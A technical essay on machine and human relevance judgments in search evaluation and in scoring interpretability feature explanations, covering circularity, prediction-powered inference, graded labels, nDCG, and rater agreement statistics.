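Information retrieval researchers disagree about whether models should make relevance judgments. Thomas and colleagues tested the idea at a major commercial search engine and report that model judgments "proved more accurate than any third-party labeler, including staff". UMBRELA is an open-source tool based on their method. At TREC in 2024, its judgments ranked the competing systems much as the human judgments did, with a Kendall's τ of about 0.89 (Otero and Parapar, 2026, *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*). Two sets of human judgments usually agree about as closely.

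Soboroff objects that a search system and a machine judge do the same task, predicting whether a document is relevant. If a model were the best judge available, one could also use it as the search system, and it would get a perfect score by its own judgments. A better system would lose points wherever it disagreed with the judge, including when it was right.

Ian Soboroff had seen a version of this problem in 2001, when he and two colleagues replaced TREC's relevance judgments with random picks from the pool of retrieved documents and scored the systems again. The best systems ranked among the worst. Aslam and Savell later explained that the random judgments had in effect rewarded systems for finding the same documents as everyone else, which penalized the best systems for finding relevant documents that the others missed.

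Clarke and Dietz describe a more recent case from the same 2024 evaluation in which UMBRELA did well. One team took documents from the pool and ranked them with a language model prompted to act as a relevance judge. The resulting run ranked 5th by UMBRELA's judgments and 28th by those of human assessors. A τ of 0.89 over all the systems doesn't rule out a large error for one of them, and such an error is more likely for a system designed to score well with the judge.

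Alaofi and colleagues found that when a model accepted a passage that TREC's assessors had rejected, the passage often contained words from the query. Similarly, a judge given the explanation "legal text" might accept an article about legal moves in chess. Lasy and colleagues try to prevent this by prompting the judge to grade each match from 0 to 4. A passage that only shares a word or a broad topic with the explanation should get a 1, which counts as a "no".

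The ceiling is probably less of a problem for much of today's work on features. Soboroff accepts that a judge can provide a useful measurement if it has more knowledge than the systems it scores, and researchers often use recent commercial models to judge features from GPT-2 or Gemma 2 2B, which are far weaker. But even a strong judge has weaknesses. Delphi explained a feature that was active on tokens ending in "u" as "short substrings", an error that Parkhamchuk and Payne blame on language models' trouble with spelling patterns. A judge with the same weakness might give the correct explanation a low score.

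### Filling gaps in human judgments

One compromise is to keep the human judgments and use a model only for the documents that no person has judged. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues tested this on a TREC collection for conversational search. They removed the judgments for documents that only one system had found, replaced them with a model's judgments, and checked how that system's rank changed. The rank could rise or fall a lot depending on the model, and the change grew with the number of judgments replaced.

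The reason is that the people and the model used different standards. In a test set of 917 passages, people gave the top grade to 23, while ChatGPT gave it to 222. A new system with many unjudged documents benefited from ChatGPT's higher grades, while older systems did not. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues therefore recommend having the model judge the whole pool, so that its bias affects every system. They used models from 2024, and current ones may be closer to the human standard, but mixing two judges is risky whenever their standards differ.

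The equivalent mistake with features would be to have people judge the active passages and a model judge the inactive ones. If the model is more lenient than the people, it will find too many matches among the inactive passages, and the feature will appear to miss more matches than it does.

Otero and Parapar divide the work by rank instead. People judge the top three documents from each system, and a small Llama model judges the rest of the top ten, with some of the human judgments in its prompt as examples. Otero and Parapar measured how well the combined labels preserved the statistically significant differences between systems, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On a collection of short passages from 2019, adding the model's judgments raised the result from 0.73 to as much as 0.93. On TREC-8, which has longer documents, adding the model's judgments lowered the result from 0.83 to at most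 0.73.

Otero and Parapar got better results on TREC-8 by having one model read the human judgments and write a description of what counts as relevant, which a second model then used instead of the examples. Nobody seems to have tested this on features, but it might suit them because a phrase such as "legal text" leaves many borderline cases open. Raters could settle a few of these, and a model could turn their decisions into fuller instructions for the judge.

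### Circularity

The run that UMBRELA ranked 5th and people ranked 28th is an example of circularity, in which a judge shares errors with the system it scores and so rewards them. In feature evaluation, this can happen when a model judges an explanation that it or a closely related model wrote. Khan and colleagues try to limit it by using two judges from different companies and keeping the lower score. Liu and colleagues had a second model repeat the scoring for 250 features. It reached the same pass-or-fail decision for 87% of the explanations of a feature's effect on output, and for 80% of those relating input to output.

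A human study can be circular too. Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP to choose images for their crowd study of image neurons. The winning method, Linear Explanations, also learned its explanations from SigLIP's labels. The researchers then combined the raters' votes with a prior from SigLIP, which is an initial probability that each image shows the concept.

The combination uses Bayes' rule. If each rater errs with probability η, and a of m raters accept an image, then

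odds of a match = (prior odds) × ((1 − η)/η)^(2a − m)

An earlier version of the study put η at 0.13 and limited the prior to between 0.001 and 0.999. If SigLIP gives an image the lowest prior and all three raters accept it, the odds are about 0.001 × 6.69³ ≈ 0.30, so the final label is only 0.23. In the opposite case, with the highest prior and three rejections, the label is 0.77. SigLIP's prior can therefore override a unanimous vote. Judging more images doesn't help, because each image still gets only three votes.

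The researchers also calculated the results with a uniform prior, which assigns every image the same low probability. The table shows the average correlation across 100 neurons in each network and the p-value for the difference between the two best-known options.

| Network | Prior | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SigLIP | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.002 |
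| ResNet-50 | Uniform | 0.126 | 0.102 | 0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | SigLIP | 0.245 | 0.157 | 0.004 |
| ViT-B/16 | Uniform | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.43 |

On ViT-B/16, the lead shrinks from 0.088 to 0.008 when SigLIP no longer influences the labels. The larger lead may be circular, but the SigLIP prior also made the labels more accurate in a test with known answers, reducing the average error from about 25% to 20%. Less noise makes a real difference easier to detect. Both effects may be present, and the published results can't separate them. Replacing SigLIP with its successor, SigLIP 2, gave much the same averages, but two closely related models may well make the same mistakes.

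Linear Explanations came first whichever way the researchers combined the votes. With the uniform prior, it still beat the three methods other than CLIP-Dissect by a statistically significant margin. So the evidence that it is among the best methods is fairly good, but the evidence that it is better than CLIP-Dissect depends largely on SigLIP.

Researchers who leave out the SigLIP prior need more human judgments, because people's judgments are noisy. In the same validation test, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as the combined method with 100 human judgments per explanation, or people alone with 800. The researchers concluded that SigLIP alone is best when fewer than 100 judgments per explanation are available, the combined method is best between 100 and 1,000, and people alone are best above that. The main study collected 540. These thresholds come from a few neurons with clear-cut concepts,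 such as animal categories, which SigLIP recognises well. For a concept that it handles badly, people would probably be the better choice even with far fewer judgments.

### Which people and which models

A model that agrees closely with the people in one study may not agree with other people. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a language model's ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of two human panels. Across four aspects of quality, the model's correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.61 with a panel of three experts, but only from 0.03 to 0.07 with a panel of five crowdworkers.

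Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at over 0.6 with the average of the other four, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain why the model failed to match the crowd. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the model did. The model's size wasn't the cause either. Across six models from the same family, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed near zero. The crowd's ratings depended partly on which article a summary came from, and hardly at all on which system had written it. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause. The experts had rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores in the second, so the procedure may explain the difference as much as the people do.

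The raters in Liu and colleagues' check were SAE researchers, who may notice token patterns that crowdworkers would miss. A machine judge that agrees with these researchers might not agree with crowdworkers, so a study that reports human agreement should describe its raters.

Agreement between models is even weaker evidence. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested 42 machine judges on answers to questions in eight Indian languages. Five of the judges rated a set of answers that three people had also rated independently. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters.

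| What was rated | Two people | Two models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language is acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer contains made-up content | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Whether the answer meets checkable requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On the first two rows, the models agreed with one another as well as people did, but they agreed with people much less. They seem to share standards, or blind spots, that people don't have. Averaging several models reduces the errors that are particular to each one but leaves the shared ones. If all pairs of models are equally correlated, the average of a very large number of them correlates with a person at

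(person–model correlation) / √(model–model correlation)

For acceptable language, that is 0.207/√0.356 ≈ 0.35, about what one additional person achieves. A very large panel of people would reach √0.357 ≈ 0.60.

The models did much better on checkable requirements, reaching 88% of the agreement between people. Explanations of features probably vary in the same way. "Arabic script" is easy to check, but with "things with a festive mood", models could easily agree with one another and not with people. Khan and colleagues use two judges, which protects against the quirks of either one but not against a mistake that both make.

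### Correcting a machine judge with a human sample

A small human sample can correct a machine judge's average error, even if the judge is circular or biased. The standard method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The model judges every input, people judge a random subset, and the difference between them on the subset corrects the model's overall rate:

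corrected rate = model's rate on all inputs + (people's rate on the subset − model's rate on the subset)

Suppose the model labels 12% of all inputs as fitting an explanation. On the random subset, it labels 12.5% as fitting, while people label 9%. The corrected estimate is 12% + (9% − 12.5%) = 8.5%. This is slightly below the people's 9% because the model's labels suggest that the subset happened to contain a higher share of matches than the full dataset.

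As long as the subset is random, the correction is unbiased however bad the model is, because the model's average error on the subset is an unbiased estimate of its average error overall. If the model shares a blind spot with the writer of the explanation, the human judgments will reveal its average effect. A prior that changes each label separately isn't guaranteed to give an unbiased estimate. However, the method estimates the rate that these particular raters would have found, so a panel of crowdworkers and a panel of specialists could still give different answers.

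How much the model helps depends on how often it agrees with people on individual inputs. Suppose people accept 36 of the subset's 400 inputs and the model accepts 50. The human judgments alone give a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. If people and the model both accept 32 of the same inputs, the correction reduces the error to about 1.2 points, about as much as 200 more human judgments would. If they both accept only 15, the error grows to 1.9 points, and ignoring the model would be better. A common refinement gives the model's judgments less weight when they are less informative.

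When a property is rare, even a judge with a small error rate can produce more false matches than true ones, as Oikarinen and colleagues note. The legal-text feature, for example, misses 4,100 legal passages among the 99,000 that don't activate it. A judge that is right 95% of the time on both legal and non-legal passages would find 3,895 of the 4,100, but it would also accept 4,745 passages that aren't legal. Counting all 8,640 as legal would lower the feature's activation rate among matching inputs from 0.18 to 0.09.

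Prediction-powered inference removes this bias, but with 200 human judgments it would have a standard error of about 1,530 passages, compared with 1,395 for ignoring the model and sampling the inactive passages evenly. The model doesn't help because its errors are more common than legal passages. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the standard error would fall to about 700.

Using the 95% judge to help choose which passages people read can give nearly the same precision. If raters judge 150 of the 8,640 passages it accepts and 50 of the 90,360 it rejects, and the researcher weights their answers accordingly, the standard error is again about 700. The estimate is still sensitive to the rejected group, since one unexpected legal passage among those 50 would add about 1,800 to it.

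## Yes-or-no labels, graded labels and the scores built on them

Every calculation so far has treated a passage as either legal text or not. But a newspaper report on a trial falls somewhere between a lease, which is clearly legal text, and a recipe, which clearly isn't. With yes-or-no labels, a rater has to group the report with one or the other. A graded judgment uses a scale such as 0 to 3, so the report can get a 1 or a 2. The extra levels may give more information about a feature, or they may mostly reflect where each rater happened to draw the lines.

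### Why search evaluation adopted grades

TREC's assessors originally labeled each document relevant or not relevant, and one sentence about the topic was enough to make a document relevant. Sormunen (2002), in *Liberal relevance criteria of TREC*, reports a project that reassessed documents for 38 TREC topics on a four-point scale. A document got 0 if it contained nothing about the topic, 1 if it only pointed to the topic, 2 if it added information without covering the topic fully, and 3 if it discussed the topic exhaustively. Six master's students made the new judgments without knowing how many of the documents TREC had accepted. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, compare the two sets of judgments.

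| New grade | Documents TREC had accepted (2,772) | Documents TREC had rejected (2,965) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, irrelevant | 25.0% | 93.8% |
| 1, marginal | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| 2, fairly relevant | 26.1% | 1.3% |
| 3, highly relevant | 12.7% | 0.4% |

More than 60% of the documents TREC had counted as relevant were marginal or worse. Yes/no scoring gives a system as much credit for finding one of these as for finding an exhaustive treatment of the topic. If systems differ mainly in how well they find the best documents, the marginal ones can hide the difference.

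Järvelin and Kekäläinen looked for this effect in five TREC-7 runs on 20 topics. When all relevant documents counted equally, the runs scored between 0.287 and 0.335 on their main measure, and no difference was statistically significant. When the three levels of relevance counted 1, 10 and 100, the runs scored between 0.211 and 0.279, and the best run was significantly better than the worst. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because 20 topics is a small sample and a different significance test found no differences under either weighting. Järvelin and Kekäläinen admit that any choice of weights is "inherently quite arbitrary", but point out that giving all relevant documents the same weight is arbitrary too.

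### Discounted cumulative gain

The measure they used is discounted cumulative gain (DCG). It adds up the value of the documents in a ranked list and counts documents further down for less, because a user is less likely to reach them. In its now common form,

DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

where gᵢ is the gain, or value, of the document at rank i. The gain can be the grade itself (linear) or 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1 (exponential), which turns grades of 1, 2 and 3 into gains of 1, 3 and 7. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives the normalized score, nDCG, which has a maximum of 1.

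Suppose five passages, ranked by how strongly they activate a feature, have grades of 3, 0, 2, 1 and 0 for its explanation.

| Rank | Grade | Divide by | Linear gain, discounted | Exponential gain, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.32 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.58 | 0 | 0 |
| DCG | | | 4.43 | 8.93 |
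| DCG of the best order (3, 2, 1, 0, 0) | | | 4.76 | 9.39 |
| nDCG | | | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Järvelin and Kekäläinen's original formula divides by log₂ i instead and leaves the first rank undiscounted. It gives 0.85 with linear gains, so the choice of discount matters more here than the choice of gains.

Average precision needs yes-or-no labels, so a researcher has to choose the lowest grade that counts as a match, and this choice can change the score even when the feature, explanation and judgments stay the same. With a cutoff of 1, the matches are at ranks 1, 3 and 4, and average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 0.81. It rises to 0.83 with a cutoff of 2 and to 1.00 with a cutoff of 3, because the only passage graded 3 is ranked first.

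nDCG doesn't need a cutoff, but its values are easy to overrate. If the five passages were in random order, the linear version would average 0.74. Even the worst possible order would score 0.53. An nDCG of 0.93 is much less impressive than it looks without these baselines.

### Preferences and magnitudes

Raters can also express degrees of relevance without a fixed scale. In a preference judgment, a rater sees two documents and picks the more relevant one, so nobody has to define the difference between a 1 and a 2. A ranking can then be scored by how many pairs it orders correctly. In the five-passage example, nine pairs have different grades, and the feature's activations order seven of them correctly.

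Comparing passages in pairs can take many judgments. Twenty passages form 190 pairs, although a sorting procedure needs fewer than 70 comparisons if the rater's preferences are consistent. Preferences also don't show whether any of the passages fits the explanation. If the explanation is "legal language", a rater could still sort twenty recipes by how legal they sound, even though none of them fits. The rater therefore also has to make at least a few yes-or-no judgments to show where in the ranking the matches end.

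In magnitude estimation, the rater gives the first document any positive number and scores the others in proportion, so a document that seems twice as relevant gets twice the number. Raters use different ranges, so researchers usually rescale each person's numbers before combining them. The raters then supply the gains that Järvelin and Kekäläinen had to choose arbitrarily. But it is hard to say what "twice as legal" means, and it makes little sense to ask whether one document is twice as much "Arabic script" as another.

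In interpretability, preferences have been useful for comparing whole features. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested an automatic score for how focused a neuron is on one concept. People compared pairs of neurons, and the difference between two neurons' scores strongly correlated with people judging the higher-scoring one to be more focused. Choosing the more focused of two neurons is easier than rating a single neuron's focus on a scale of 0 to 3.

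### Graded scales for features

Bricken and colleagues used a graded rubric in 2023 to compare SAE features with neurons by hand. Raters scored their confidence in an explanation, how well it matched the feature's activations, how well it matched the feature's effect on the model's output, and how specific it was. The rubric gave each feature and its explanation a single total, which doesn't show which inputs lowered it.

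A year later, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 individual activations for each of four features. A 3 meant that the explanation cleanly described the highlighted text that activated the feature, and a 2 that it was loosely related to that text or fit something nearby. A 1 meant that it was only vaguely related or fit a more distant part of the passage, and a 0 that it was irrelevant. The strongest activations got high grades, and the grades fell as the activations weakened. The researchers had chosen the four features because they were straightforward to interpret, so the features aren't representative.

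The Golden Gate Bridge feature shows what grades can add. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. With yes/no labels for "the Golden Gate Bridge", a passage about another San Francisco landmark and a recipe would both get a "no". Grades would distinguish a feature that responds weakly to related ideas from one that responds weakly to random text. They would not settle whether the feature's name is a good one. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, and grading related landmarks leniently could make that worse.

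The scale also combines how closely the explanation fits with where in the passage it fits. A passage can get a 1 because it is only vaguely about the topic, or because it is clearly about the topic but the topic appears far from the highlighted words, and an average grade can't distinguish these cases.

The purity score in *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a middle grade to remove doubtful cases. A language model rates each passage 0 if it doesn't express the explanation, 1 if it partly does and 2 if it clearly does. Puri and colleagues assume that a concept is either present or absent, so they discard the 1s, rank the remaining passages by activation and compute average precision. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a study of explanations written in a structured language, follows the same procedure.

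Discarding the 1s avoids having to decide whether borderline cases match, but it also favours the feature. Suppose the four passages that activate a feature most have grades of 2, 1, 2 and 0, in that order. Average precision is 0.83 if the 1 counts as a mismatch and 1.00 if it counts as a match. It is also 1.00 if the 1 is discarded, so the score does not drop when the feature responds more strongly to a partial match than to a clear one.

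These cases aren't rare. In one comparison of rating models by Puri and colleagues, GPT-4o gave 24,766 passages a 1 and only 19,716 a 2. Discarding the 1s removed 56% of the passages that fit their explanations at least partly, close to the share of relevant documents that Sormunen found to be marginal. The smaller GPT-4o mini also agreed with GPT-4o least often on the 1s, giving the same grade for only 45% of them, compared with 93% of the 0s and 79% of the 2s. Although this compares two related models rather than people, it suggests that the middle grade was much less clearly defined than the other two.

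### What a ranking score leaves out

In the five-passage example, the best possible order included only those five passages. A better order exists if the dataset contains other passages with a grade of 3 that activate the feature less, or not at all. Järvelin and Kekäläinen's normalization uses all the known relevant documents for a topic, including those a system didn't find. With five or more such passages elsewhere in the dataset, the best possible top five would all have a grade of 3, and the linear nDCG would fall from 0.93 to 0.50.

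The length of the list limits even this correction. Once there are enough 3s to fill the ideal top five, further missed matches don't change the score.

Normalizing within the list can also hide a poor fit. Grades of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 are in the best possible order, so they score 1.00 even though no passage fits the explanation well. The sizes of the activations affect the score only through the ranking, which is the same whether the second-place activation is nearly as strong as the first or a hundred times weaker.

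Purity covers more than the top of the ranking, but its sample is heavily tilted toward strong activations. For each feature, Puri and colleagues rate 50 of the most strongly activating passages and 450 others, drawn in equal numbers from four ranges: the bottom half of activations, the 50th to 75th percentile, the 75th to 95th, and the top 5%. In the legal-text example, the sample would contain about 83 legal passages, and the feature would be active on about 65 of them. If all active passages are treated as tied, and all inactive ones as tied at zero, average precision would be about 0.74 on this sample, compared with 0.18 × 0.90 + 0.82 × 0.05 ≈ 0.20 over the full 100,000 passages. The formula gives every rated passage the same weight, so it doesn't correct for how the sample was drawn. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that purity was unstable from one random draw to the next.

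In one of Puri and colleagues' examples, a feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation is just "belt". Purity is high even though the explanation is too broad. The problem shows up in a companion score called clarity, which measures whether new texts that a model writes from the explanation activate the feature more than ordinary passages do. Texts about belts mostly don't. Purity and clarity differ here because they are computed from different inputs, so grading the passages more finely wouldn't have helped.

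### Two tests for a score

Whatever the labels, the formula that combines them with the activations should detect an explanation that is too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with the pet neuron, for which neither the match rate nor the activation rate alone can single out "pet". Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of inputs that are both active and matching by the number that are active, matching or both. It is 1 only for "pet", compared with 0.67 for "dog", 0.50 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

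They turned this idea into two sanity checks. Both start with a neuron and its correct or best-fitting concept:

1. In the missing-labels test, each matching input loses its label with a probability of one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow.
2. In the extra-labels test, randomly chosen non-matching inputs gain a label until the number of matches has roughly doubled, which imitates an explanation that is too broad.

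The score should fall in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues count a fall only if it exceeds 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score passes if it falls for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. It must meet this threshold both for real neurons from vision and language models and for simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

Applying the two changes to the legal-text example shows how a score can fail.

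| Score | Original labels | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate among active inputs | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Activation rate among matching inputs | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy | 0.958 | 0.974 | 0.908 |
| F₁ | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Correlation | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Doubling the labels slightly raises the match rate, because a few of the 100 active passages that weren't legal now count as matches. Removing labels leaves the activation rate unchanged. It also raises accuracy (the share of passages on which the label and the feature agree), because the feature was inactive on most of the legal passages. F₁ and the correlation fall in both cases.

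Of the 18 scores that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F₁, IoU and AUPRC. Cosine similarity resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the means. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. The table shows how often these five scores and four of the failing ones fell for real neurons.

| Score | Fell with labels removed | Fell with labels added | Result |
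|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
| F₁ | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| Match rate among active inputs | 98.7% | 0% | fail |
| Activation rate among matching inputs | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |

Most failures happen when the concept is rare. If a concept fits one input in 10,000 and a neuron matches it perfectly, doubling the number of inputs labeled as matching lowers accuracy by only 0.0001, because nearly all inputs neither match the concept nor activate the neuron, and accuracy counts them as correct. SAE features are often that rare, so this is a serious problem for scoring them.

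Average precision as Puri and colleagues use it is a borderline case. The AUPRC that passed treats the activations as the truth and the labels as the prediction. Purity does the reverse, ranking inputs by activation and checking them against the labels. This corresponds to Oikarinen and colleagues' inverse AUPRC, which fell for at least 95% of real neurons in both tests. But inverse AUPRC failed the simulated extra-labels test when the concept fit half of all inputs, because doubling the labels then makes every input a match and any ranking perfect. In the test on neurons with known functions, it scored 0.69, compared with 0.88 for correlation.

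### Why passing isn't enough

Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score. The tests make large changes to the labels, and almost any fall in the score counts as a pass, so a score could pass and still barely distinguish "legal text" from "legal text and tax advice". The labels were also known in advance, so the results don't show how careless or biased raters would affect a score.

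Real explanations don't go wrong at random. One that is too broad covers related inputs, such as other animals, and these errors might be harder for a score to detect than random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues checked this by replacing the random extra labels with those of real broader categories, and the results were nearly identical. This makes the tests more convincing, but they still have other limits. For example, cosine similarity passes them even though it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

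A score may also pass a test with one way of sampling inputs and fail it with another. Correlation, for example, fails the extra-labels test with top-and-random sampling. nDCG over the top twenty inputs would fail that test for the same reason as the match rate. The published tests used only yes/no labels, so they don't show which scores work best with graded labels.

### When grades are worth collecting

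Grades add information when passages can match the explanation to different degrees and the feature's activation rises with the degree of match. A small pilot can check both. Raters grade perhaps a hundred passages drawn from the whole range of activations, with some passages repeated. If the average activation rises from each grade to the next and the repeated grades mostly agree, the levels are worth keeping. If repeated judgments often switch between 1 and 2, that distinction is mostly noise and the two levels can be merged with little loss. If the grades are stable but passages graded 1 activate the feature no more than passages graded 0, the feature doesn't respond to partial matches, and the scale isn't at fault.

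The middle levels of a graded scale are of little use for an explanation like "Arabic script". For "things with a festive mood", raters may agree on which of two pictures is more festive but not on which deserves a 2, so pairwise preferences would probably work better than grades.

A rater's mistakes also affect grades and yes/no labels differently. Suppose a second rater gives the first of the five passages a 2 instead of a 3. Linear nDCG falls from 0.93 to 0.91, and average precision with a cutoff of 2 doesn't change. With a cutoff of 3, no match remains and average precision is undefined. A disagreement changes a yes/no label only if the two grades fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, but the effect on the score can then be large, whereas a graded score changes a little with each disagreement. Steep gains weaken this advantage of graded scores because one judgment can then determine most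 of the total. With exponential gains, the first passage supplies 78% of the list's DCG.

The simplest way to use grades is to calculate precision and recall separately for each level of relevance, without assigning gains. Järvelin and Kekäläinen had proposed this method earlier, and it also works for features. If 20% of the passages that activate a feature are about the Golden Gate Bridge and another 50% are about related landmarks, the match rate is 0.20 with a strict cutoff and 0.70 with a lenient one. Reporting both rates is more informative than reporting an average grade. A researcher who wants a single figure should fix the cutoff before looking at the scores, because choosing it afterwards could raise average precision from 0.81 to 1.00 in the five-passage example.

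## Whether disagreement between raters is error

Suppose three raters judge whether a newspaper report on a trial fits the explanation "legal text", and two say it does. A researcher can treat the third vote as a mistake and record a match. But the explanation may not settle whether such reports count, in which case nobody made a mistake. Adding raters will bring out the right answer if the disagreement is noise, but if the explanation is vague, they will still disagree, and the money would be better spent on rewriting the explanation.

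A single set of votes rarely shows whether a disagreement between raters is an error. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), a study of search evaluation, lists three possible causes of disagreement: inattention, different ideas of relevance, and different thresholds for accepting a document. It notes that nobody knew how much each contributed.

### Kappa and prevalence

With three or more raters, researchers often use Fleiss' κ, which corrects for chance agreement in the same way as Cohen's κ. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that give the same answer, averaged over inputs. If two of three raters say "yes", one of the three pairs agrees. For yes/no judgments, chance agreement is y² + (1 − y)², where y is the share of all votes that are "yes". κ is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when observed agreement equals chance agreement.

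*Beyond Top Activations*, the crowd study of neurons in image classifiers, reports four values. The explanations in the main study came from automatic methods, while those in the validation test were ImageNet categories that the researchers had picked for being unambiguous.

| Raters | Explanations | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Main study, ViT-B/16 | 0.19 |
| Crowdworkers | Main study, ResNet-50 | 0.27 |
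| Crowdworkers | Validation test | 0.40 |
| Three of the researchers | Validation test | 0.77 |

The gap between the last two rows is good evidence for the noise view. Both rows cover the same concepts, and careful raters mostly agreed on them. The crowdworkers had strong approval records, but a 15-image task took only about 15 seconds in the researchers' own trials. The comparison only covers clear concepts, though. No researchers re-rated the main study, where some explanations were unusable. One method sometimes gave "Undetermined Selectivity" as its explanation, and even a careful rater couldn't tell which images fit that.

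It's tempting to read the first three rows as a scale of vagueness, but κ also depends on how many inputs match. Suppose two raters each give the wrong answer on a random 23% of inputs, which is the error rate that the researchers estimated for the crowdworkers. The raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their observed agreement is 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.646 at any prevalence. If half of the inputs match, each rater says "yes" half of the time, chance agreement is 0.5, and

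κ = (0.646 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.29

If only 5% of inputs match the explanation, each rater says "yes" to 25.7% of inputs, mostly by mistake. Chance agreement rises to 0.618 and κ falls to 0.07, although the raters are as accurate as before.

The same raters would have a κ of 0.27 if a third of the inputs matched and 0.19 if a sixth did. The difference between the two networks in the main study could therefore come entirely from how often the sampled images showed the concept. A study that reports κ should also report the share of "yes" votes, since readers otherwise can't tell whether a low κ comes from rare concepts or unreliable raters.

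### Unstable judgments and stable rankings

Information retrieval researchers have known since the 1960s that assessors disagree, and their main response has been to check whether it matters. The best-known test is Voorhees's *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000). For 48 topics from TREC-4, the person who wrote the topic and two other assessors independently judged the same documents. NIST used 14 assessors in all. Where a topic had more than 200 relevant or 200 non-relevant documents, the second and third assessors judged a random sample of 200 of that kind.

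The usual statistic in this literature is overlap, the number of documents that both assessors accept divided by the number that at least one accepts. Overlap with the topic's author was 0.42 for one new assessor and 0.49 for the other. These figures are too high for the pool as a whole. According to *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, the new assessors reread an average of 91% of the documents the author had accepted but only 14% of those the author had rejected, so the sample missed many documents that only the new assessor would have accepted. Extrapolating to the whole pool lowers the overlaps to about 0.30 and 0.35. The estimated shares of the pool for the first pair are as follows.

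| | Second assessor accepts | Second assessor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Author accepts | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Author rejects | 4.8% | 87.0% |

These two assessors agree on 91% of documents, mostly because they reject the same ones. Each rejects roughly half of the documents the other accepts, and κ is about 0.44.

Voorhees then scored the TREC-4 systems with different combinations of the judgments. Kendall's τ between the resulting rankings averaged 0.938, so about 3% of system pairs swapped order. NIST reports similar results with other queries, other scoring measures and judgments that combined several people's opinions. According to *Assessors Agreement* (2016), by Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, Lesk and Salton had found the same pattern in 1968, and one reason they gave was that assessors disagreed mainly about borderline documents.

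Because the rankings are stable, people who only want to compare search systems can usually ignore whether the disagreement is noise. But stable rankings don't settle that question. The scores themselves change with the assessor, and a researcher studying a feature often wants to know its score.

Voorhees's assessors also judged much longer documents than the passages raters usually see when judging features. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the experiment on a 2019 collection that is closer to feature judging. Its 43 queries average about eight words and have no description or narrative. Its documents are passages of about 30 words, and its relevance scale has four grades. Eight search researchers made new judgments, two for each query.

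On the four-grade scale, κ between the original assessor and the new ones was only 0.11 to 0.19. Merging the grades into yes and no raised it to between 0.28 and 0.31. In a pilot, the annotators had been unsure how to tell a relevant text from a highly relevant one, so some of the disagreement was about the scale. The system rankings again changed fairly little, with a τ of 0.90 when the alternative judgments could include those of the original assessor and 0.88 when they came only from the new ones.

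Systems that use large language models, or were trained on their output, changed rank the most under the new judgments, and several dropped. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of tuning on one popular collection have fitted systems to the opinions of its original assessors. To check, they turned the new annotators' combined grades into a ranking and scored it against the original judgments, as if it came from a search system. It reached an nDCG of 0.81, while the best existing systems reach 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 would agree with the original assessors more closely than other competent people do. An explanation reworded many times to score well with one rater, or one machine judge, could likewise end up fitted to that judge.

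### Experts, students and crowdworkers

If disagreement were only random error, less reliable raters would add noise but wouldn't favour particular systems. In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) compared three kinds of judge. Gold judges were task experts who had written the topics, silver judges were task experts who hadn't written them, and bronze judges were non-experts who hadn't written them. Agreement was low between all three groups. On 33 topics, τ between the system rankings from gold and silver judgments was 0.96 or 0.94, depending on the measure, but between gold and bronze it was only 0.73 or 0.66. Bailey and colleagues concluded that bronze judges may not be an adequate substitute for experts.

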